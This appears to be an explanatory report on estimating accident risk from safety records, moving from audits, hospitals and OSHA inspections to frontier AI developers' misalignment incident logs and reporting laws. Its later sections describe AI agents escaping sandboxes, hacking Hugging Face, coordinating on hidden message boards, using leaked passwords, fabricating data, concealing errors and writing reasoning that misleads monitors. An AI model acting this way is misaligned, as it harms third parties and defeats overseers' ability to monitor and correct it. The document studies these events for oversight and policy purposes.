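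Sometimes even the comparison group has had no accidents. The statistician Andrew Gelman faced a similar problem in estimating the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election, because there have been only 50-odd elections. Gelman (2005) recommends measuring how often a more common precursor happens and using a model for the remaining step. If a refinery has three events a year in which only one safeguard was left to prevent an accident, and that safeguard fails once in 100 demands, the refinery should expect about 0.03 accidents a year. This estimate is only as accurate as the tests of that safeguard, because a failure rate of once in 20 demands would raise it to 0.15.

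### One bad audit among 1,000 sites

Suppose 10 of an organization's 1,000 sites have a serious accident in a given year. Auditors had given 100 of the 1,000 sites a bad report beforehand, including 4 of the 10 that had accidents.

| | Accident | No accident | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad audit | 4 | 96 | 100 | 4% |
| No bad audit | 6 | 894 | 900 | 0.67% |
| All sites | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |

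The *likelihood ratio* measures how far the audit should move an estimate. It compares how common bad audits are at sites that go on to have an accident (4 in 10, or 40%) with how common they are at the rest (96 in 990, or 9.7%). Dividing one by the other gives about 4.1. To apply it, write the base rate as odds and multiply:

**odds after reading the record = odds before × likelihood ratio**

The odds before considering the audit are 10 to 990. Multiplying them by 4.1 gives about 4 to 96, which is a risk of 4%. A site with a bad audit is six times as risky as a site without one (4% against 0.67%), but multiplying the 1% base rate by six would overstate the risk as 6%, because the base rate already includes the sites with bad audits.

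The audit is informative, but 96 of the 100 marked sites have no accident that year. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on the response. Inspecting the 100 marked sites would reach 4 of the 10 heading for an accident, compared with an average of 1 for 100 sites chosen at random. Closing all 100 for a year would be much harder to defend. A good audit is only mildly reassuring, since its likelihood ratio is about 0.66 and 6 of the 10 accidents happen at sites with a good audit.

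Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms if the danger is rare enough. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects only about 1 baby in 250,000. The test would catch 99.9% of real cases. About 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative before her, and Winkler and colleagues estimated a false positive rate of 1 in 14,000. These figures gave her a 5.3% chance of having the disorder.

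They also applied the rule of three to the false positive rate as a precaution, which raised it to 3 in 13,000 and cut the baby's estimated risk to under 2%. This cautious assumption made the danger look smaller. Assuming, to be careful, that bad audits are very common at safe sites has the same effect. It's better to use best estimates in the calculation and show the uncertainty in the result.

With only 4 accidents among the 100 marked sites in this example, the true risk at such sites could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The likelihood ratio can also go out of date, for example if managers start to earn bonuses for good audits. In most industries nobody has measured one. The mining data, which are among the best available, imply a ratio of only about 1.02 for one more near miss in the previous year.

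### When a second record agrees with the first

Suppose an outside engineer also tests a random sample of each site's shut-off valves. Sites that later have an accident fail this test 60% of the time and other sites 20% of the time, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 3. A site that has already had a bad audit starts with accident odds of 4 to 96. A failure triples those odds to 12 to 96, a risk of about 11%. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 (40% divided by 80%) and lowers the risk to about 2%.

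Both results assume that the test and the audit are independent, meaning that the test separates dangerous sites from safe ones as well among badly audited sites as among sites in general. This may not hold if the auditors gave bad reports because they had seen the same valves fail. Every badly audited site would then fail the engineer's test, and failing it would leave their risk at 4%. If the audit and the test overlap only partly, the risk is somewhere in between. For example, if 60% of the badly audited sites that go on to have an accident fail the test, and 40% of the other badly audited sites do, the ratio is 1.5 and the risk after a failed test is about 6%.

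Treating overlapping warnings as independent can greatly overstate the risk. The Texas City refinery had at least eight written warnings before its explosion, but several described the same overdue inspections and shortage of money. Someone who started from a risk of 1% and treated all eight as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have calculated a probability above 98%.

A reader can check whether records overlap by tracing each one to its source. An internal audit, a regulator's citation and a newspaper story may all come from a single list of overdue valves, in which case they count as one piece of evidence. An engineer's test and a hospital bill are more likely to add new evidence, since different people produced them for different reasons. Where the overlap is unclear, a reader can calculate the risk assuming full overlap, then assuming full independence, and report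 the range, here 4% to 11%.

### A hospital score that failed

In 2013 England's hospital regulator, the Care Quality Commission, began combining about 150 indicators into a risk score for each hospital trust. The indicators included death rates, waiting times, whistle-blowers' reports and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. The regulator gave each indicator 0, 1 or 2 points and expressed the total as a percentage of the maximum. In *Intelligent Monitoring?*, Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016) compared these scores with the ratings inspectors gave, on average 77 days later, in 103 inspections of 90 trusts.

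Inspectors rated care as "inadequate" or "requires improvement" in 39 of 50 inspections of high-risk trusts (78%) and in 43 of 53 inspections of low-risk trusts (81%). The likelihood ratio of a high-risk score was therefore about 0.9. A high score was very slightly reassuring, if anything, although with so few inspections the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4. (The paper calls the 43 missed cases false positives, which has the terms backwards.)

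The score was somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. In the highest of the six risk bands, inspectors rated 6 of 27 "inadequate", compared with 7 of 76 in the other bands, a likelihood ratio of about 2. The data are compatible with a ratio from 1 to 4, and this cut-off gave the strongest result of the several that Griffiths and colleagues tried. They report that it classified 73% of inspections correctly, but a rule that never called any trust inadequate would have been right 87% of the time.

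They could not establish why the score failed, but they suggest that weighting all the indicators equally may have obscured the useful ones. The scoring rules make this plausible. A trust entered the highest-risk band with about 21 points out of a possible 300, and most bands were only about three points wide. Two bad marks on irrelevant indicators added four points, which was enough to move a trust up a band.

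Weighting the indicators might not have been enough to fix the tool. The regulator's previous tool did weight its hundreds of indicators, and *Wisdom of patients* reports that critics faulted it for its complexity and for poor and late data. A figure for a whole trust can also hide one bad ward. The ratings may be partly at fault too, since *Accounting for failure* notes that people have often questioned how objective inspectors' judgements are.

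Even a perfect score would have spared few trusts an inspection, because four-fifths of the inspections ended in one of the two poor ratings. The regulator has since replaced the score after checking which indicators were most closely related to ratings, according to UKRI's *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*.

### A workplace model that did better

The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, can visit fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. From 1999 to 2014, its largest inspection program listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates two years earlier, and in many areas software randomly chose which of them to inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used this random selection to measure the effect of inspections. Their sample contained 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010, mostly of factories, warehouses and nursing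 homes. They counted an injury as serious if it kept someone off work, so the category includes many sprained backs. They found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9%.

Johnson and colleagues then trained a statistical model on half the sample to predict how many serious injuries each workplace would have, based on its injury history, working hours, industry, past inspections and other characteristics. In the other half, its predictions accounted for 68% of the variation between workplaces. A second model predicted how much each workplace would benefit from an inspection. With the two models, they could estimate how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had made the same number of inspections but chosen the workplaces differently.

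| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual program |
|---|---|
| Highest injury rates two years earlier (actual program) | 1 |
| Most injuries in the past four years | 1.9 times |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 times |
| Largest predicted benefit from inspection | 2.2 times |

Most of the gain comes from counting injuries over four years, which needs no machine learning. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) explains that a single year misleads because a firm with one bad episode every 20 years can land on the list just after it has fixed the problem. Workplace size probably explains some of the gain too. OSHA ranked workplaces by injuries per worker, while the models predicted the number of injuries, which favours large workplaces where one visit can protect more people. Size must also account for part of the 68%.

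The published figure makes the effect of the inspections look more certain than it is. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by the foundation that supported the study, reports that the researchers' pre-planned analysis found a 4% reduction in injuries, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The later estimate probably differs partly because it accounts for comparison workplaces that OSHA inspected in later years. Employers also reported their own injuries, and an inspection might change how fully they do so.

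When OSHA updated its inspection program in May 2025, it still sent inspectors to the workplaces with the highest reported injury and illness rates, according to ISHN's *OSHA Updates Inspection Program For Workplaces With Highest Injury, Illness Rates* (2025). It has not switched to choosing workplaces by prediction.

### Why the results differed

The researchers working on OSHA's data had a much easier task than predicting hospital inspectors' opinions. They predicted injuries largely from earlier injuries at the same workplace, and there were many of those. If 2.4 injuries are 9% of the total, a typical workplace on the list would have had about 27 serious injuries in five years without an inspection. The hospital score was meant to predict an inspector's opinion from a mixture of flu vaccinations, waiting times and deaths, and only 13 inspections ended in the worst rating.

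The OSHA model also got its weights from the data, and the researchers tested it on workplaces left out of its training data. They checked that models trained on data from 2001 to 2006 still worked on the 2007 to 2010 lists. The hospital regulator chose its indicators after a broad consultation and gave them equal weight. Consultation can identify what experts care about, but someone still has to check whether those things predict the outcome.

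Neither study concerns explosions or other disasters. A reader who wants to predict one is closer to the hospital regulator's position than to OSHA's, because there are few past cases and nobody has fitted the weights. It usually makes more sense to predict a more common event of the same kind, such as a gas leak, and to estimate separately how often a leak becomes an explosion.

### Stating the judgement

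A figure such as 4% means little unless it comes with the type of accident, the period and the comparison group. For the invented site with the bad audit, a usable statement might read:

> The chance of a serious accident at this site in the next 12 months is about 4%, and probably between 1% and 10%. About 1% of comparable sites have one each year. The bad audit raised the estimate, but the inspection report did not, because it lists the same overdue valves as the audit. The estimate will rise to about 11% if a random sample of shut-off valves fails an independent test, and fall to about 2% if the sample passes.

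The period matters because yearly risks add up. If nothing changed, a site with a 4% risk each year would have about a one in three chance of an accident within ten years.

Winkler and colleagues argue for being "candid" by showing the whole range, though some people would prefer to report only the upper limit of 10%, to be safe. An insurer who used the upper limit for every site would rate new sites as the most dangerous simply because their records are short. The upper limit is still useful for decisions where an error in one direction would do far more harm than an error in the other, such as whether to move offices away from a tower full of flammable liquid.

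People most often leave out the last two sentences of the statement. From these, the site's managers learn what evidence would help them, and the reader learns what to ask for next. The evidence should be something a person can obtain, such as a test result or the date an action was first opened, rather than "a better safety culture".

Neither one accident nor one year without an accident can show that a 4% estimate of a site's annual risk was wrong. Someone who judges many sites can keep the estimates and later compare them with the accidents that occurred. Of 100 sites with an estimated risk of 4%, about four should have an accident within the year. If twelve do, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the estimates were too low.

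## What frontier AI developers' incident records can show

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also keep safety records. Most of these concern *misalignment incidents*, in which a model acts against what its developer or user intended. The records became a public issue in 2026, after models at OpenAI broke into another company's servers during a test.

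### The records

Many of these models now work as *agents*. A copy of the model gets a task and tools, such as a web browser, and carries out a long series of steps on its own. The developer can store a transcript of each run, often including the *chain of thought*, the reasoning the model writes before it acts. Most of the other records are selections from these transcripts or arguments based on them.

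| Record | What it contains | Closest older record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Every step of one run | Patient's chart | Far too many for people to read |
| Monitoring alert | A run that software flagged | Gas alarm | False alarms and missed cases |
| System card | Test results for a new model | Equipment test certificate | The developer chooses the tests |
| Risk assessment | An argument about how dangerous a model is overall | Internal audit | The developer usually judges itself |
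| Security incident report | A reconstruction of one breach | Accident investigation | Covers only breaches that somebody noticed |

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers who use its models, explains that an alert means someone needs to review what the agent did. An alert doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed instructions, and monitoring can miss cases, so the number of alerts doesn't show how often agents disobeyed.

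Risk assessments are the most readable of these records but the hardest to check. Anthropic has published reports on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. It concluded that the risk was low but not negligible as of summer 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog*. How much weight that conclusion deserves depends on the tests and transcripts behind it.

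### What OpenAI's agents did

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Their agents worked in *sandboxes*, which are isolated virtual computers, and for many tasks OpenAI had not given them internet access or any way to contact other agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to get internet access and contact one another. Some left notes for other agents in an internal system, which became an unauthorized message board.

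In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Agents that were stuck on their assigned problems looked for answers on other companies' systems and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own network. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated separately. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says they found that about 1,200 agents had used a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

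OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice what was going on.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff let the test run on |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed an internal service | The security team closed a known hole and rebuilt the service; hacking tests then resumed |
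| 19 July | Another security alert, about a week after the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI began stopping the runs and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board, although other staff had seen it in May and June. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Sabin quotes it. The blog post published the same day says "should have", which admits a misjudgement as well as a missed opportunity. Both documents add that this is clear only in hindsight.

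Two OpenAI employees apparently warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The New York Times reported this in September, and the AI critic Gary Marcus reproduced its account in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time. The case resembles BP's at Texas City and should be read with the same caution about hindsight, but this warning was more specific than most. OpenAI has since confirmed that its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the tests in which the agents broke out.

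A second case came to light only because of outsiders. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The agents had used the wiki to swap answers to timed research tasks. A moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

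The edit history also shows that someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco first browsed the wiki on 21 June, apparently by hand, and that the posts stopped the next day. If that visitor was an employee investigating the posts, OpenAI knew about them more than ten weeks before the public did.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," it wrote, meaning that such findings went into research papers and system cards. It had handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, which has a disclosure process. BP made a similar distinction when it logged vapour releases from the drum at Texas City as environmental events. A company doesn't need to hide anything for an event to drop out of the record that outsiders read, because filing it under another heading is enough. (Whether the law required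 a report is a separate question. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model mainly responsible.)

On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will investigate and disclose such behaviour, with deadlines for the simpler cases. *“Not solved”* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six cases involved unreleased models or training runs. In one, a model searched for leaked passwords to other services, used one it found, and invented company earnings figures when it still couldn't get the real ones.

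Ten days later, the news site Axios reported a much larger number. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. These ranged from failed attempts to get around a restriction to successful escapes from sandboxes, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

### Tens of thousands of what, out of how many?

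Two companies with identical problems could publish incident counts that differ a thousandfold, depending on how they define an incident. The Hugging Face breach could count as one break-in, 700 participating agents, or more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. Similarly, one of OpenAI's six reports covers 27 separate occasions when a model wrote itself unauthorized instructions. Mills's article does not define an incident, so its total may describe thousands of unrelated events or a few large ones.

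The total number of test runs is just as unclear. Mills's sources said that developers conduct hundreds of thousands of them, or more. If there were 30,000 incidents, one run in ten went wrong out of 300,000, but one in 1,000 out of 30 million. AINews reported that by March 2026 OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents, and that each common type of misbehaviour made up less than 1% of them. A rate that low can still mean many incidents, since 1% of 30 million runs is 300,000.

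Dividing incidents by the number of runs can also mislead, because some runs are far more likely than others to lead to an incident. The hacking test that led to the breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that did an unusually large amount of reasoning on a task drove most of the incident.

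A developer could lower its incident rate by adding ordinary tasks. Suppose agents misbehave on 5% of impossible tasks and 0.1% of ordinary ones. With 1,000 impossible tasks and 9,000 ordinary ones, the overall rate is 0.59%. Another 10,000 ordinary tasks lower it to about 0.35%, although the agents behave exactly as before. It's better to ask for separate rates for long and short runs, and for tasks with and without a legitimate solution.

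### When the monitoring changes

A developer can count an incident only if it was monitoring the run. In the invented figures below, the monitor is assumed to catch every incident in the runs it watches.

| | Runs | Incidents that happened | Share of runs watched | Incidents recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| September, same behaviour | 100,000 | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
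| September, half as many incidents | 100,000 | 500 | 80% | 400 |

If a developer goes from monitoring 20% of runs to monitoring 80%, the number of recorded incidents quadruples even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. If the model also causes half as many incidents per run, the number recorded still doubles.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in 2026. Before the breach, it monitored many of its largest training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the hacking tests. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which capable models use tools. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released later that year, also lists monitoring of complete runs among its new protections. The broader monitoring should have raised OpenAI's count of misalignment incidents in the autumn even if its models had improved, so a rise alone would be weak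 evidence that they had become more dangerous.

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs monitored corrects for the amount of monitoring only if those runs are typical. A developer that monitors its riskiest work first will see its incident rate fall as it extends monitoring to safer work. OpenAI's unmonitored runs happened to include the dangerous work, so a list of what it wasn't monitoring would have been more useful than the share of runs it monitored.

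Incidents can also come to light long after they happen. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in its six cases during the previous six months, but the earliest case took place the October before, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Taken literally, OpenAI's statement means it took at least four months to notice that case. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a burst in September, when the framework came out, so it makes more sense to plot them by the date they happened.

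### Provoked or spontaneous

Developers test models in situations designed to elicit misbehaviour so they can learn when it occurs. Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs. According to Mills, Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the task could not be solved any other way.

A figure like this 1.5% has to be combined with an equally important estimate of how often the situation arises in ordinary use. If one run in 1,000 gave the model a task it could solve only by escaping, and it tried to escape in 1.5% of those runs, as in the test, there would be about 15 attempts in every million runs. Nobody has published an estimate of how often such tasks arise.

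The Hugging Face breach falls between the two categories. OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but only a target inside the test, and it had left out many of the protections in its customers' versions. When it later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The breach is therefore strong evidence about the risk inside OpenAI, which had been running its models in the original setup, but it is weak evidence about what a ChatGPT user will encounter.

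Ordinary use sometimes reveals problems that tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had paused internal access to a model built to work on its own for long periods, after the model misbehaved in ways that the tests before its release to staff had not captured. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post results only in the company's chat system, but it got around its sandbox and posted them on a public website. OpenAI heard about the escape because the model announced its results, and the newsletter thezvi raises the possibility that a model that escaped for some other reason might not announce anything.

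OpenAI has tried out new models on de-identified conversations to bring its tests closer to real use. In a study of 1.3 million such conversations, half of its predictions of how often a model would misbehave after release were off by a factor of 1.5 or less, according to AI Brief (2026). *The Core Methodology*, another summary of the study, reports that test prompts designed to be difficult predicted the real rates less well. The study is good evidence that developers can forecast common misbehaviour, but it helps much less with rare misbehaviour. By the rule of three, something that never appears in 1.3 million conversations could still happen as often as once in every 430,000, which is about 230 times a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations.

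### Which catastrophe would it precede?

The test for precursors described earlier also works on AI incidents, but the results are less certain because nobody has seen the accident that these incidents might precede.

| Incident | Serious accident it might precede | What still stood in the way | Count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Agents disable systems that people's lives depend on | The agents were looking for test answers, and some refused to take part | Yes |
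| Agent uses a leaked password | The same | Whatever the password did not unlock | Undecided |
| Posts on the German wiki | Many agents coordinate an attack unseen | Unknown | Undecided |
| Model tells itself to ignore its developer's messages | Developer loses control of a model | Sandbox and monitoring, of unknown quality | Undecided |
| Model invents earnings figures | None likely | Not applicable | No |

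The first row depends on whether an agent's lack of interest in doing damage counts as a safeguard. It is more than luck, because developers train models to avoid harm. But the transcripts suggest it was unreliable. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorization, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others saw the same message board and declined to join. Even if this restraint counts as one safeguard, it's hard to name a second, so the breach belongs in the count.

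People at OpenAI disagree about how worrying the incident is. The company has called it a "warning shot", but according to Mills's sources, some staff regard it as a one-off that better controls and less unusual testing will keep from happening again. Many security experts think basic precautions would have stopped several of these incidents. They may be right, but Anthropic and Meta reported soon afterwards that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. When three developers leave out the same precautions, the chance of such omissions is part of the accident risk.

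The three undecided rows are the more typical result. Most published descriptions omit which protections were still working, so a reader can't tell a serious event from a trivial one. A sentence in each report identifying those protections would be more useful than an exact total.

### Where the comparison with older industries breaks down

Estimates of accident risk at a mine or refinery start from a base rate, but there is no base rate for AI catastrophes. Suppose five companies had each trained frontier models for four years without a catastrophe. Those 20 company-years would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 0.15 catastrophes per company per year. Even that limit is too low, because models from the early years could not have hacked anything important, so their clean record is irrelevant to the risk from present models.

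Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio when no catastrophes have occurred. Gelman's method of counting precursors and estimating how often they lead to disaster doesn't solve this, because nobody knows how to measure that frequency for break-ins by AI agents.

Models also don't last long enough to build up a record, since a developer may replace one within months. After the breach, OpenAI locked away the research model that was mainly responsible and later released GPT-6 Astra. A new model may have different faults. A company's habits change more slowly, so the parts of an incident report about people probably stay relevant for longer. At least seven weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and OpenAI's decision to begin stopping the runs. A reader could compare that interval with the one in the next incident, whatever model is involved.

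Runs of the same model are also not independent observations, because all copies share the same faults. At OpenAI, copies passed each other methods for getting around restrictions. A model could therefore complete a million runs without trouble and then fail in hundreds of later runs in the same week.

A model may hide its mistakes, which is the most unusual difficulty with these records. Managers and miners at Upper Big Branch also hid mistakes, but the hazard they worked with was coal dust, which can't conceal anything. In one of OpenAI's six cases, a model in training tried to conceal its errors and make up missing data. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that a model that complies under one form of oversight may not comply under another. A long stretch without incidents could therefore mean that the model behaves well, or only that it behaves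 well when it recognizes a test.

Developers have relied on the chain of thought to tell these apart, but it is becoming less dependable. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that researchers told several models to answer one question while writing out reasoning about something else, and only GPT-6 Astra managed it. OpenAI concluded that this ability makes written reasoning less trustworthy evidence of alignment. If flagged thoughts become rarer from one model to the next, a reader should check whether unauthorized actions have become rarer too, because a model can't remove the traces of its actions merely by writing different thoughts.

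### Searching the logs again

AI developers that store their transcripts have a large advantage over the other organizations discussed here, because they can search those transcripts again with a better monitor, or for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of at the time. A hospital can't go back and watch last year's operations, and nobody can measure the gas that was in a mine last March.

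After the breach, OpenAI searched the transcripts of a training run that had helped produce the responsible model. It found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their tools and sent unauthorized messages as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. None of this appeared in the company's incident log. In a separate project, OpenAI had AI models search stored ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood got worse, then determine whether ChatGPT had caused it.

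Old transcripts also let a developer correct for expanded monitoring. The developer can apply the same monitor to random samples of runs from March and September and compare the results. This would correct for the change from 20% to 80% in the earlier example, provided the company had kept transcripts of the runs it wasn't monitoring.

Searches done in hindsight need careful reading, though. OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim resembles a forecast tested on the data used to make it. The test of OSHA's injury model avoided this weakness. OpenAI also has not said how many false alarms the monitor would have raised in the same week. An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the staff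 who received one let the test continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the failure to act more directly than a better monitor would.

Reviewers can also use stored transcripts to measure the capture rate, much as they do with hospital charts. Suppose a monitor flags 300 of 100,000 runs, and people confirm 240 of them as incidents. Reviewers then read 2,000 randomly chosen unflagged runs and find 4 more incidents. That implies about 200 missed incidents in all the unflagged runs, so the monitor caught roughly 55%. Because this estimate rests on only 4 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 32% to 82%, but even a rough capture rate would make a developer's published count much easier to interpret.

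Such a check depends on complete and unaltered transcripts. ChatGPT users can stop OpenAI from using their conversations to improve its models, which also keeps those conversations out of searches like the one for worsening moods. The agents that got into OpenAI's network also obtained credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools. Two useful questions for a developer are therefore how long it keeps its transcripts and whether it stores a copy that its agents can't reach.

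## Deciding what AI developers must report, and how fast

AI developers can search their own transcripts, but outsiders learn only what a developer chooses to disclose or what a rule makes it report. California already had such a rule when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the state said the breach did not meet the rule's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

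Whoever drafts a reporting rule must decide which events it covers, how serious they must be, whether near misses count, how soon developers must report, and what a report must contain. The threshold for seriousness matters most, because developers don't have to report an event that falls below it, even if the deadline is 24 hours.

### California's definition

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

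1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

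A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. In practice, only deception by a model can trigger a report before anyone is harmed.

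If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. This deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. These summaries could alert officials to trouble before anyone is hurt, but a developer can report that the risk is low without listing the escapes it considered. The public can also report incidents through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. That could help with cases like the posts on the German wiki, which outsiders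 made public.

### Other rules, binding and voluntary

Starting on 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026).

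The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Both periods start when the developer becomes aware of the event.

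The broadest definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, which use "super intelligence" to mean the most advanced AI. One of its ten voluntary practices is to notify the government. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. According to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), the agencies also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They count an escape that harms nobody as a full incident, although it would be a near miss in hospital terminology.

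OpenAI has also set its own reporting rules, in a disclosure framework it published in September 2026. Any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other organizations, are given more time. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish a case can appeal to senior leaders.

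### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

Several of these rules did not exist or were not in force in July 2026, so the comparison applies them in hindsight.

| Rule | Events it covers | Does it cover the breach? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; deception that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | No, according to the state |
| New York and Illinois laws | Critical or other specified safety incidents | Not in force until January 2027 |
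| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breaches; serious harm | Probably, if the code covers the model |
| Federal guidance (voluntary) | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework (voluntary) | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to disclose | Yes, probably on the slower track |

California's SB 53 probably wouldn't require OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing published suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The remaining ground is deception, which has three conditions, and it is doubtful that the breach meets any of them. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a network vulnerability doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. They did it during a hacking test, so OpenAI could say that the test was designed to provoke such behaviour, although OpenAI had wanted attacks only on targets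 inside the test. Whether the breach demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk is also a matter of judgement.

The deadlines would have made little difference. OpenAI linked its test runs to Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its role the next day. The EU code would have given it until 25 July to report, and California's 15-day limit would have given it until 4 August.

A lower threshold could have made a large difference. OpenAI staff saw agents on the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. That was probably already a control incident under the federal definition. An early report might have achieved nothing, since the staff who saw the agents let the testing continue. But whoever wrote it would have had to work out how the agents were getting online, and the leaders who handled the July crash might have learned from it about the message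 board, which they didn't know existed.

OpenAI's own framework covers harmless cases that every binding rule leaves out, and the company says it leans towards disclosure when a case's importance is unclear. But its firm deadlines apply only to the simplest cases. The two best-known incidents of 2026 would probably have gone on the slower track because they involved outside organizations, Hugging Face and the owners of the German wiki.

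### Too few reports, or too many

In the older industries, a regulator that is told only about serious harm gets few reports, because fatal accidents are rare even across a thousand chemical plants. The problem is worse for AI because there are so few developers. If five companies each had one reportable incident per decade, the state would get one report every two years. To clearly distinguish a halving of that rate from chance, the state would need about 24 reports from before the change and 12 from after it, which would take almost a century to collect.

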